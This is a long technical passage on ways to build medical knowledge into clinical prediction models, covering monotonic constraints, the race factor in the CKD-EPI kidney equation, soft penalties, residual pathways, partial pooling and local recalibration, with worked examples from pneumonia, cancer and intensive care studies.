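Measuring insulin helps to estimate the constants in a glucose model. In *An Analysis of Glucose Effectiveness*, participants received a known dose of glucose and gave 12 to 30 blood samples over three to six hours, with insulin measured as well. *A graphical method for practical and informative identifiability analyses of physiological models* confirms that the constants in a related model, including insulin sensitivity, are identifiable in theory. But in routine care, many different values of these constants may fit a few noisy glucose readings almost equally well.

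Modellers can also fix some constants in advance. For a model of long-acting insulin, *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* set the volume in which insulin spreads to 0.048 litres per kilogram for everyone and forced two absorption rates to be equal. These constraints make the remaining constants identifiable but add another built-in prior. The fixed volume may be wrong for a patient with sepsis whose tissues have filled with fluid, and the fitted constants would then change to compensate.

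### When the correction replaces the physiology

Adding a neural network to the equations creates a further identifiability problem. In the hybrid m + f, the network f can learn to cancel the known physiology m and replace it with a learned pattern. The hybrid would still contain the equations but would behave like a flexible model, including at doses unlike those in the training data. Its forecasts under usual treatment might not reveal the problem.

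To prevent this, Zou and colleagues trained the version with a correction in two stages. They first fitted the equations and their changing parameters, then froze them and trained the correction only on the remaining error. Meir and colleagues also froze the known part, and they started the correction networks with small weights so that the physiology would dominate early in training.

Freezing is a disadvantage when the equations omit a cause. In the steroid example, the first stage would set the baseline to 150, leaving no error for the correction network to correct. The hybrid would keep its physiological form but have the wrong baseline, so its predictions would fail when the steroid stopped. To avoid this, developers need data in which the missing cause varies, or a reliable baseline value from another source.

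## Rules about the direction of an effect and adjustments for patient groups

Designers need a value for every constant in the equations to predict how far insulin lowers glucose, but often they know only the direction of an effect, for example that higher lactate doesn't lower the risk of death. They can build this in as a monotonic constraint, a rule that predicted risk never falls (or never rises) when one input increases and the others stay the same. The data still determine the size and shape of the effect.

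### How models enforce a direction

In logistic regression, the training program only has to keep the input's weight at or above zero. Boosted trees are harder to constrain because many splits can use the same input. If a tree splits patients by lactate and the low-lactate branch gets the higher risk score, the program must reject the split or give both branches the same score. *Monotonic Constraints*, a documentation page for the popular boosted-tree library XGBoost, warns that constraints can rule out every available split, in which case the program makes none.

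Even if the first split is in the right order, later splits can break the rule. Suppose the low-lactate branch scores 0.3 and the high-lactate branch 0.6. A further split by age could give older patients with low lactate a score of 0.7. The simplest method in *Monotonic Constraints in LightGBM* uses the midpoint, 0.45, as a limit. Later splits in the low-lactate branch can't produce a score above 0.45, and those in the high-lactate branch can't produce one below it. If every tree follows the rule, their sum does too. The limit makes trees less flexible, since they can't give older patients with low lactate a score of 0.55 even if the data support it. Newer methods set looser limits.

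In an additive model, developers can also correct an input's curve after training. Isotonic regression does this by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. For example, if four equally common lactate ranges have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

InterpretML, a library for boosted additive models, offers constraints as a setting. Before adding it, the developers warned in the GitHub thread *Monotone models* that models constrained during training tend to shift the prohibited effect to correlated inputs. A model that can't lower predicted risk for high lactate might instead lower it for acidic blood, which often occurs in the same patients.

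### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that compared ways to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a method that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, they would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

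The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma pattern, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they had received more intensive treatment. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but its developers could see the negative weight and change it.

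Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, which also included some pairs of inputs, to data from 14,199 of these patients. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Retraining without asthma as an input might not be enough, because the model could learn the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the data.

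An example with invented numbers shows how a constraint can make predictions worse at one hospital and better at another. At hospitals A and B, 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and 11% of those without asthma die. Hospital A sends patients with asthma to intensive care, and 6% of them die. Hospital B gives them ordinary care, and 18% die. Both models in the table learn from a very large number of patients at A, but one has a rule that it can't predict a lower risk because of asthma. This model fits A's data best by predicting the same risk for everyone.

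| Model trained at A | Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without | Log loss at A | Log loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 6% | 11% | 0.3346 | 0.3676 |
| With the rule | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.3359 | 0.3616 |

The rule increases the error at A by about 0.001 and reduces it at B by about 0.006. More data from A wouldn't remove the increase there, because the pattern is real at A. The rule also leaves the prediction for patients with asthma at B far below the true 18%, because it specifies only the direction of the effect. If B treated these patients as A does, the rule would only add error.

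Whether to use the rule also depends on the purpose of the prediction. If A's managers want to compare expected deaths with actual deaths, 6% is the right prediction for patients with asthma, and the rule would wrongly raise it to 10.5%. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, similarly calls the original pneumonia model correct for insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

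A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know a patient's risk without intensive care. Hospital A's records contain little information about this risk for patients with asthma, because nearly all of them received intensive care. The constraint prevents the model from treating asthma as a reason to send someone home, but it doesn't estimate the risk. That would require data on similar patients who received ordinary care, such as those at Hospital B.

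### Nine rules for prostate cancer

Vallon and colleagues' prostate cancer study, described earlier as an example of underspecification, measured how much accuracy models lose when they must follow direction rules. It used US cancer registry data on 85,432 men diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 who then had surgery or radiation. The models used 23 inputs to predict ten-year survival, which was 74.9%.

The researchers asked five clinicians how survival would change if each input rose and everything else stayed the same. If most of them agreed on a direction, the researchers discussed the input further with the team's main clinical expert. They settled on nine inputs that should never raise predicted survival:

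- age and other illnesses
- four measures of the cancer's stage
- the level of PSA, a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer
- two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope

To check a model, they gave every test patient the same value of one input, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. Besides the erratic effect of tumour stage, boosted trees without constraints also violated the expected direction of effect for PSA and the second Gleason pattern. This happened in ranges with many patients as well as few, so a shortage of data can't fully explain it. A neural network also violated the expected direction for stage, but its curve had a very different shape.

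The researchers then used XGBoost to retrain the boosted trees with the nine constraints. As reported earlier, this raised AUROC only with the smallest training sets, and the same was true of average precision. Reversing all nine rules lowered performance at every training size they tried. The correct rules were therefore harmless because they agreed with the data, not because the model could perform equally well under any set of rules.

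The rules still affected individual predictions. The average gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the training set grew, but levelled off above zero. To find out whether clinicians would notice the difference, the researchers showed six clinicians charts of each model's five most influential inputs for 216 patients. The clinicians preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more. Doctors who review predictions one patient at a time may therefore miss an effect in the wrong direction.

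The study probably makes survival look worse than it was, because the researchers excluded men who were alive at their last contact if it came less than ten years after treatment, but kept men who died within those ten years. This bias matters less for comparing two models on the same patients than it would for using either model in a clinic.

Outside medicine, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) also reports modest and often negligible accuracy costs when boosted trees predict loan defaults.

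### When worse cancer predicts fewer recurrences

Constraints can also conflict with a strong trend in the data. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used data on 435 patients from a UK bladder cancer trial, 153 of whom had a recurrence. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with the earliest stage, Ta, but in 28.4% of those with the more advanced stage T1.

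Abbas and colleagues changed one input at a time to the next worse value and checked whether the predicted risk fell. In boosted trees without constraints, it fell in 74.3% of cases for tumour stage and 90.2% for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the cancer. Logistic regression gave carcinoma in situ a negative weight in all 50 training runs. When the boosted trees had constraints on seven inputs, the predicted risk never fell, and their AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 without constraints.

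In the asthma example, forbidding a real pattern made predictions worse for patients from the same source as the training data. That didn't happen here, because the model recovered the lost information from its 11 unconstrained inputs. The constrained model made almost no use of stage and carcinoma in situ. The researchers had removed inputs that directly repeated those two, but others could still be correlated with them. Part of the reversed pattern may therefore remain in the model, and a test that changes one input at a time wouldn't find it.

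Abbas and colleagues think the reversal probably arose because patients with more advanced disease received more intensive treatment, but they couldn't test this directly with the trial data. They also cite evidence that, in patients on long-term BCG (an immune treatment for bladder cancer), stage and grade predict progression and death, while earlier recurrences and the number of tumours predict recurrence. Stage may therefore have little effect on recurrence under modern treatment, so a model that gives it almost no weight could be about right.

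The constraints didn't improve predictions at new sites. When the researchers held out groups of sites from training, the versions with and without constraints both had an AUROC of 0.721. But all the sites belonged to one trial, so their treatment policies may have differed less than those of ordinary hospitals, and the benefit in the asthma example depends on a difference in treatment policies.

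### Effects that change direction

Data cannot override a monotonic constraint, so the constraint causes lasting errors where the true effect changes direction. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, risk was low at body temperatures from 36 to 40°C, somewhat higher from 32 to 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C. Risk followed a similar U shape for heart rate and was high below 30 and above 125 beats per minute.

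Suppose 20% of 50 patients with a temperature below 36°C die, compared with 8% of 950 patients in the normal range. A model whose predicted risk can never fall as temperature rises would predict 8.6% for all 1,000. This is less than half the true risk for the cold patients, but it is close to the true risk for everyone else, so average accuracy would barely fall. Developers can avoid this problem by replacing temperature with two inputs, degrees below the normal range and degrees above it, and requiring predicted risk to rise with each.

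The right direction for a rule can also depend on the outcome and on other inputs. For pneumonia deaths, a rule that risk rises with age seems reasonable, and Caruana used one to remove an implausible drop in risk after age 100, where there were few patients. But in Caruana and colleagues' model of 30-day readmission, babies aged 3 to 15 months had a higher risk than older children. Even for pneumonia deaths, the added risk from cancer was highest in the youngest adults. The age rule applies with cancer held fixed, so it could prevent the model from fully fitting this pattern. The direction of some effects also differs between hospitals, as a later section shows for albumin.

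### A race term in a kidney equation

Some clinical formulas build in a fixed number for a group of patients. The best-known example is an equation for the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. To measure GFR, staff track how quickly the body clears an injected substance. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. In 2009, a research group called CKD-EPI published this equation:

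GFR = 141 × min(C/k, 1)ᵃ × max(C/k, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black

C is creatinine in mg/dL, k is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and a is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.38, the estimated GFR is 141 × 0.596 × 0.656, or about 55. If his record lists him as Black, it is 55 × 1.159, or about 64. A GFR that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test result could lead to a diagnosis for a man who is not listed as Black but not for one who is.

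The factor of 1.159 came from data that CKD-EPI pooled from ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black. On average, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood at the same measured GFR, which researchers commonly attributed to greater muscle mass. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) shows that the groups also differed in health: 11% of the Black participants had diabetes, compared with 37% of the others, and 3% were potential kidney donors, compared with 17%. The equation didn't adjust for these differences, so the factor may partly reflect which studies the participants came from.

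Once laboratories adopted the equation, the factor became a hard constraint, because measurements from a hospital's own patients couldn't change it.

Critics object that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single factor ignores the diversity among Black people. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* describes the concern that overestimating kidney function delayed specialist and transplant referrals for Black patients. The main argument for keeping the factor is that without it, the equation may underestimate kidney function in Black patients, which can lead to unnecessary diagnoses and wrongly rule out drugs that are unsafe at a low GFR.

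### Accuracy before and after

Some US hospitals dropped the race factor. In 2021, Inker and colleagues published a new equation, fitted to the same data without race, and compared it with dropping the factor from the old one. For the 60-year-old man above, the new equation gives about 59 regardless of his race. The researchers tested the equations on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in GFR.

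| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the factor | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

These results can support both critics and defenders of the race factor. The 2009 equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants, but the difference in error between the two groups was 3.2 with the race factor and 7.6 with either equation that left it out.

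Refitting an equation without race can't close the gap in error between Black and non-Black patients. The equation has to give the same estimate to any two people with the same creatinine, age and sex, so if their true GFR differs on average between the groups, refitting only shifts error from one group to the other. When Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the training data from 0 to 100%, the error in each group changed but the difference between the groups stayed the same.

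The choice of equation mattered less for individual patients. With all three equations, 85% to 90% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value. The overestimate in Black participants also depended on how the studies had measured GFR. After the researchers corrected for these differences in measurement, the 2009 equation was unbiased for Black participants and underestimated GFR in the others.

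New equations that used creatinine and a second blood marker, cystatin C, without a race term had smaller differences between the groups than those that used creatinine alone. Over 90% of their estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value. Inker and colleagues recommend using cystatin C more widely, which would require faster and cheaper testing.

The race factor's effect on accuracy also depends on how advanced the kidney disease is. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race* examined Black Americans with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. Their measured GFR averaged 31.8, while the 2009 equation's estimates averaged 34.9 with the factor and 30.1 without it. Leaving the factor out was more accurate for these patients, some of whom were close to qualifying for a transplant.

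Lower estimates can also affect treatment. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early drug trials. When the factor was dropped from the 2009 equation, the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need an adjusted dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. But *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations on Antidiabetics Among Black Patients* found that switching to the 2021 equation had little effect on the dosing of diabetes drugs in 300 patients. The studies differ in both drugs and equations, and the 2021 equation lowers estimates for Black patients less than dropping the factor does.

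### The same equations in other countries

The factor came from data on African Americans, and it doesn't seem to apply to Black people everywhere. In *Estimating Kidney Function in HIV-Infected Adults in Kenya*, removing it made estimates more accurate, as an earlier study had found in South Africa. Differences in diet and muscle mass may explain this. *How to estimate glomerular filtration rate in sub-Saharan Africa* notes that physical activity and nutrition also affect creatinine at a given level of kidney function.

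Equations without race can also be inaccurate abroad. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* (2026) compared estimates with measured GFR in UK patients. The 2021 equation underestimated GFR by 7.6 for Black patients but overestimated it by 7.5 for South Asian patients, which could delay treatment for the South Asian group. Only 72.6% of all its estimates were within 30% of the measured value, slightly more than the 68.9% for the 2009 equation. The 2009 equation's race factor did not address the error for South Asian patients because it divided people only into Black and non-Black.

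In the European study *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, the choice of equation reversed which groups had higher estimates of kidney function. With the 2009 equation, participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had estimates 3.2 to 4.6 higher than participants of non-African descent. Without the race factor, or with the 2021 equation, their estimates were about 9 to 10 lower. These figures compare estimates with one another, so they don't show which equation is more accurate.

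England's guideline body, NICE, stopped recommending the adjustment in 2021 and asked for research on which equations work best for ethnic minorities. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), a large English study, couldn't determine which work best because too few Black and South Asian patients took part.

There is even less evidence for intensive care. Inker and colleagues used data from outpatients without other serious illnesses and warn that their results may not apply to acute care. The pneumonia patient's creatinine could change from day to day as the kidneys fail or recover, so an equation fitted to people with stable kidney function could be wrong for a patient of any race.

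## Letting the data overrule the prior

Designers can build medical knowledge into a model as a starting point that evidence can change, instead of fixing it permanently, as the 2009 kidney equation did with its race factor.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned from data | When the prior yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The rule and the cost of breaking it | The rest of the model | When breaking the rule reduces the error by more than it costs |
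| Residual path | The form of a constrained part of the network | The weights of that part and of a flexible part beside it | When the constrained part leaves errors that the flexible part can explain |
| Partial pooling | The assumption that hospitals vary around a shared average | The average, the spread and each hospital's own value | As a hospital gathers patients, and sooner if hospitals differ a lot |
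| Recalibration | The original model | One or two numbers that shift or stretch its risks | Only for the overall level and spread of risk |
| Fine-tuning | The starting values, and sometimes part of the model | New values for the rest | As local data accumulate |

### Putting a price on breaking a rule

In the invented asthma example, 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma died at hospital A, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose designers discourage the model from treating asthma as protective, but don't forbid it. If v is the amount by which asthma lowers the log-odds of death, training minimises

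total log loss + λv²

The penalty applies only when asthma lowers the risk. Hospital A's data fit best with v = 0.66. With λ = 10 and 3,300 patients, the fitted v is half that, 0.33, and the model predicts a risk of 8% for patients with asthma. With 33,000 patients, v is 0.60 and the prediction is 6.4%. The total log loss grows with the number of patients while the penalty doesn't, so v gets closer to 0.66 as patients are added.

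A squared penalty is equivalent to a normal Bayesian prior. Here λ = 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22 in log-odds, so the designers consider it unlikely that asthma lowers the odds of death by much more than a fifth. Developers often try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts best for patients they held back from training. This lets them find the best weight from the error formula without knowing how wrong the prior is.

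Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues (2025), in *KEEP*, used such a penalty to combine a code hierarchy with patient data. They first took random walks through a network of diagnoses joined by "is a kind of" relations, and gave codes that appeared on the same walks similar embeddings. They then adjusted the embeddings to predict how often two diagnoses occur in the same patient, minimising

co-occurrence error + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖²

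where wᵢ is the embedding of code i and wᵢ⁰ is its starting value from the hierarchy. They set λ to 0.001 for all codes, but its effect still depends on how common a code is. A common diagnosis occurs alongside many others, and the errors on all those pairs can outweigh the penalty. A rare one has few pairs, so its embedding stays close to where the hierarchy put it. SMI, described earlier, has no such adjustment.

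The table compares KEEP with embeddings from either source alone. The two agreement columns show correlations measured in UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 people. The AUPRC columns measure prediction of peripheral vascular disease in UK Biobank patients with diabetes, and of readmission after emergency care in MIMIC-IV.

| Embeddings | Agreement with hierarchy | Agreement with co-occurrence | AUPRC, vascular disease | AUPRC, readmission |
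|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.103 |
| Patient data only | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.113 |
| KEEP | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.122 |

KEEP lost very little agreement with the hierarchy and matched the patient data better than embeddings trained on those data alone. Its largest gain was for vascular disease, the rarest of the study's eight outcomes at 1.7%. All three methods scored 0.22 for heart attacks, which 9.6% of the patients at risk had.

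Elhussein and colleagues advise hospitals with little data to raise λ. This advice follows from the error formula if the hierarchy is about as accurate for those hospitals' patients as for other patients. The study didn't test this across hospitals, because each prediction model was trained and tested on patients from the same source.

### A flexible path beside a constrained one

A penalty needs a measure of how badly the model breaks the rule. For a symmetry, designers can avoid measuring this by building two paths into each layer of a network. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, add the output of a layer A that obeys the symmetry to that of an unrestricted layer B. Training then penalises the weights of both, but those of B far more:

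‖A‖²/(2σₐ²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²), with σₐ much larger than σ_b

If the part of the model with built-in medical knowledge can explain the data, using the flexible part only increases the penalty. If the built-in part leaves a consistent error, the flexible part learns to correct it. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) calls the flexible part the residual pathway and describes the same penalty.

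Finzi and colleagues tested this on simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the two-path network predicted about as well as a fully constrained one. When they added wind, which made the symmetry approximate, the two-path network did better than both the constrained and unconstrained networks. When they built in the wrong symmetry, the constrained network failed, and the two-path network did about as well as the unconstrained one.

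Another experiment used convolution as the constrained path. On small photographs, the error rate was 37.6% for an unconstrained network, 12.0% for a convolutional one and 12.6% for the combination, so keeping the flexible path added only 0.6 percentage points of error. However, in one simulated robot task the two-path network made training unstable, and in another it predicted the robot's movements less accurately than an ordinary network.

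None of these tests used clinical data, but chest X-rays have the kind of approximate symmetry the method suits. A network that treats mirror images alike could use its flexible path to learn that the heart points left. Another option is to enforce symmetry strictly for some transformations, such as small tilts of the film, but not for others, such as reflections. *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration* (2025) lists several methods of relaxing symmetry, including this one, and criticises most of them for working only with certain architectures or lacking theoretical guarantees.

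The flexible path can correct a prior only if the training data show where the prior fails. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) gives a geometric example, using an artificial task that breaks rotational symmetry along the vertical axis. If the training examples differ only by rotations around that axis, even a rigidly symmetric network can fit them, so training doesn't push a less rigid network away from symmetry. Similarly, data from a hospital that treats only adults can't show that a rule fails in children.

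### Choosing how finely to group patients

The data can also determine how much detail of a hierarchy to use. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UdonCare, which uses the ICD-9 hierarchy to sort patients into groups. A further step is meant to remove group-specific information from the model's representation of each patient, so that predictions stay accurate in groups the model hasn't seen.

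To choose the groups, UdonCare gives every node in the hierarchy a score:

score = exp(purity) + 0.5 × coverage × depth

Purity is the average similarity between the node's embedding and those of the codes below it. Coverage is the share of all codes that lie below it, and depth is its level divided by the number of levels. The program works up from the bottom. It merges a node's children if the node scores higher than all of them, and keeps them separate if it scores lower than all of them. In mixed cases, it tries both and keeps whichever separates the groups better. It redraws the groups several times during training as the embeddings change.

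On MIMIC-III, this produced a single group for all types of heart failure but left several codes for acute rheumatic fever separate because their embeddings were scattered. Hu and colleagues also tried grouping all codes at the same level of the hierarchy. The two middle levels worked better than the broadest or the finest, but neither was best on both MIMIC databases, and UdonCare outperformed all four.

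They then trained models on eICU hospitals in three US regions and validated them externally in the Midwest. For readmission, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.513, the best competing method 0.602 and UdonCare 0.621. A model trained on Midwestern patients reached 0.693, so UdonCare closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary training and training on local data. But this was one held-out region, and the ordinary model was so close to guessing that it left a lot of room for improvement.

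Adding hierarchies for procedures and drugs changed the results slightly and inconsistently, mostly by no more than one percentage point. For readmission, the number of nodes used for grouping rose from 438 to 1,097, and the share of patients who shared a grouping with at least one other patient fell from 89.4% to 53.8%. Patients with the same disease were split up because they took different drugs. The added medical knowledge wasn't wrong, but it made the groups too small to be useful.

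### ReTA: a decision at every visit

KEEP and UdonCare set the influence of the prior once for each code or group. ReTA, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *Import What You Need*, turns outside knowledge on or off for each hospital visit when it predicts the diagnosis groups of the next one.

Before training, the researchers turned the checked lists of complications described earlier into about 1,000 templates. Each has a vector summarising a disease and a small graph of related conditions. For sepsis, the graph runs from shock to kidney injury to respiratory failure. ReTA then goes through a patient's visits in order:

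1. It builds a graph of the visit's diagnoses and their broader categories.
2. It retrieves the 20 templates most similar to the current diagnoses and the patient's history.
3. A small network, the policy, chooses one of 41 actions. It can add one of the 20 templates as features ("soft import"), add one as a piece of graph ("hard import"), or skip.
4. The main network makes its prediction from the result.

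Soft import adds the template's information to the embedding of every diagnosis in the visit. Hard import adds new nodes and links, so information can pass between diagnoses that had no direct connection. Both are soft constraints, despite the name "hard import", because later layers can learn to ignore what either one adds.

The policy learns by trial and error from a reward:

reward = (loss without the template − loss with it) − 0.1 × (nodes added / nodes in the visit)

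The second term applies only to hard import. If a visit has 40 nodes and the template adds 8, hard import must reduce the loss by more than 0.02 to earn a positive reward, while skipping always earns zero. The policy therefore skips the prior at visits where it predicts that outside knowledge will help too little, which happened at 31% of visits on MIMIC-IV.

On MIMIC-IV, ReTA's AUPRC was 35.2%, compared with 33.1% for KARE, the strongest baseline in the earlier comparison. To test whether the policy's choices mattered, Chen and colleagues shuffled ReTA's actions across visits while keeping the number of each action the same. AUPRC fell by 1.40 points on MIMIC-IV and 1.09 on MIMIC-III. These drops are about two thirds of ReTA's lead over KARE on each dataset, so most of the advantage seems to come from using knowledge at the right visits. Using a template at every visit lowered AUPRC by 0.64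 points.

The gains were larger for rare diagnoses:

| Occurrences of the diagnosis | Transformer | KARE | ReTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| Fewer than 5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 |

ReTA's AUPRC was 5% higher than KARE's for the common diagnoses and 42% higher for the rare ones. The number of rare diagnoses is unclear because the paper reports 33 diagnosis groups in one place and 283 in another.

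ReTA's weak point is its measure of when the base model needs help. The base model is trained first, and the policy then receives an uncertainty signal equal to 1 minus the highest probability that the base model gives to any diagnosis. The signal is therefore low when the base model gives a high probability to a wrong diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that skipping fails in this case. The signal is also low when the model predicts with high probability that a patient's high blood pressure will appear again, even if its prediction for a rare kidney disease is very uncertain. A simple rule that used only this signal to choose among skipping, soft import and hard import did no better than the shuffled actions.

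For predicting death, the signal is 1 minus the predicted risk, which doesn't measure uncertainty. A patient with a predicted risk of 1% gets a value of 0.99, although the model is nearly certain that the patient will live.

The reward can also fail to correct a mistake, because the policy learns little from an error if no available action changes the loss much. In one example, a patient's fatigue and nausea fitted both a stomach virus and adrenal insufficiency, a dangerous lack of hormones. The penalty for hard import made the policy less likely to add a graph, so it used soft import with the template for the virus and missed the adrenal insufficiency.

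In what Chen and colleagues call "cross-dataset" tests, ReTA trained on MIMIC-IV had an AUPRC of 33.1% on MIMIC-III, only 1.1 points lower than when it was trained on MIMIC-III itself. In the opposite direction, the loss was 3.1 points. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, so these tests cover a change of period and coding system but not a change of hospital. Chen and colleagues leave tests on separate groups of patients to future work.

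### What the home data can't settle

All these methods can let the training data overrule a prior, but the training data may be a poor guide to other hospitals. In the asthma example, the penalised model's estimate moved closer to hospital A's 6% as the number of training patients grew, while the true risk at hospital B was 18%. Tuning λ on held-back patients from A would make this worse, because the lower risk is real at A and, with enough patients, a weaker penalty would always score better.

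Hospital A can use its own records to estimate every term in the earlier formula for the best weight at a second hospital, B, except ρ, the correlation between hospitals. A hard constraint has the same problem, because it sets the weight on A's data to zero without evidence that zero is right for B.

Developers therefore need information from outside the home hospital, either from a group of other hospitals or from the new hospital itself.

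### Learning the weight from other hospitals

Partial pooling treats each hospital's value as a draw from a shared distribution. Suppose that, across many hospitals, patients with a rare diagnosis have an average death rate of 18%, and that true rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation τ of 4 percentage points. A new hospital has treated 40 such patients, and 25% of them died. With the outcome variance of 0.16 used earlier, the weight on the hospital's own rate is

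0.04² / (0.04² + 0.16/40) = 0.29

and the estimate is 0.29 × 25% + 0.71 × 18% = 20%. With 400 patients and the same death rate, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 23.6%. A hospital with no patients yet would start at 18%, and τ would indicate how far off that might be.

The weight now depends on differences between hospitals, which the home data lacked. But estimating τ precisely takes many hospitals. Even with unlimited patients in each, the standard error of τ² is about 100% of its value with three hospitals, 50% with nine and 20% with 51. Pooling also assumes that the new hospital resembles the others, which would be doubtful for a children's hospital joining a group of hospitals that treat adults.

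For more complicated models, developers can hold out one hospital at a time and choose the weight that works best on the hospitals left out. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, did this with 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases on three continents. For each database in the training set, their models minimise

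sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × number of observations × (average error)²

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary training. A larger γ pushes the average error towards zero in every database, so the model can't make up for predicting too high in one by predicting too low in another. The built-in assumption is that new hospitals will differ in the same ways as the training hospitals, but more strongly, and γ sets how much more strongly.

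The researchers trained on six databases and set aside the three they expected to be most unusual, including one from a Chinese children's hospital. For boosted trees that predicted creatinine a day ahead, values of γ above 1 could reduce the squared error by about 3% at the children's hospital and by about 1% at several others. But a developer wouldn't know which value to use. Holding out one training database at a time usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which suited the six similar databases but was too small for the unusual ones. Two of the six, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same hospital, so leaving out one still left that hospital in training, which may have lowered the selected γ further.

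Tuning γ on held-out hospitals works when the new hospital is about as different from the training hospitals as they are from one another. Experts could instead set γ by judging how unusual the new hospital is, but their judgement doesn't translate directly into a value. Londschien and colleagues found that in linear models the best γ fell about tenfold whenever they made the ordinary penalty on the model's weights ten times stronger.

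### Using a small local sample

If the new hospital has some outcomes of its own, the simplest adjustment is recalibration:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

To recalibrate a model, developers estimate a, and sometimes b, from local patients and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the asthma example, the flexible model from hospital A predicts an average risk of 10.5% at hospital B, where 11.7% of patients die. Changing only a corrects the average by multiplying everyone's odds by 1.13. For patients with asthma, predicted risk rises from 6% to 6.7%, still far below their true risk of 18%. For the others, it rises from 11%, which was already correct, to 12.3%. Recalibration corrects the overall level of risk, but two patients with the same predicted risk under the old model still get the same prediction.

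Correcting the effect of asthma takes much more data than correcting the overall death rate. With 200 local patients, the standard error of the overall death rate is 2.3 percentage points. Only about 20 of those patients have asthma, so the standard error of their death rate is 8.6 points.

Fine-tuning can change individual effects. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues minimise

local error + α‖β − β₀‖²

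where β holds the new weights and β₀ the weights learned from other hospitals. This has the same form as KEEP's penalty, but the prior is now another hospital's model instead of a medical hierarchy. For boosted trees, they keep every split and replace the value at the end of each branch with a mix of the old value and one fitted to local patients. Branches that no local patient reaches keep their old values. In both cases they choose the strength of the prior by testing it on parts of the local data, so the weight is tuned for the hospital that will use the model.

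Londschien and colleagues found that the best approach depends on the number of local patients. With very few, the outside model works best unchanged, because the local data are too noisy even for choosing the weight. With more, fine-tuning works best, and with a large number, a model trained only on local patients does. These thresholds vary greatly between hospitals. For predicting creatinine at the Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched one trained on all the outside data. They also cite earlier work on the same collection of databases, in which quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

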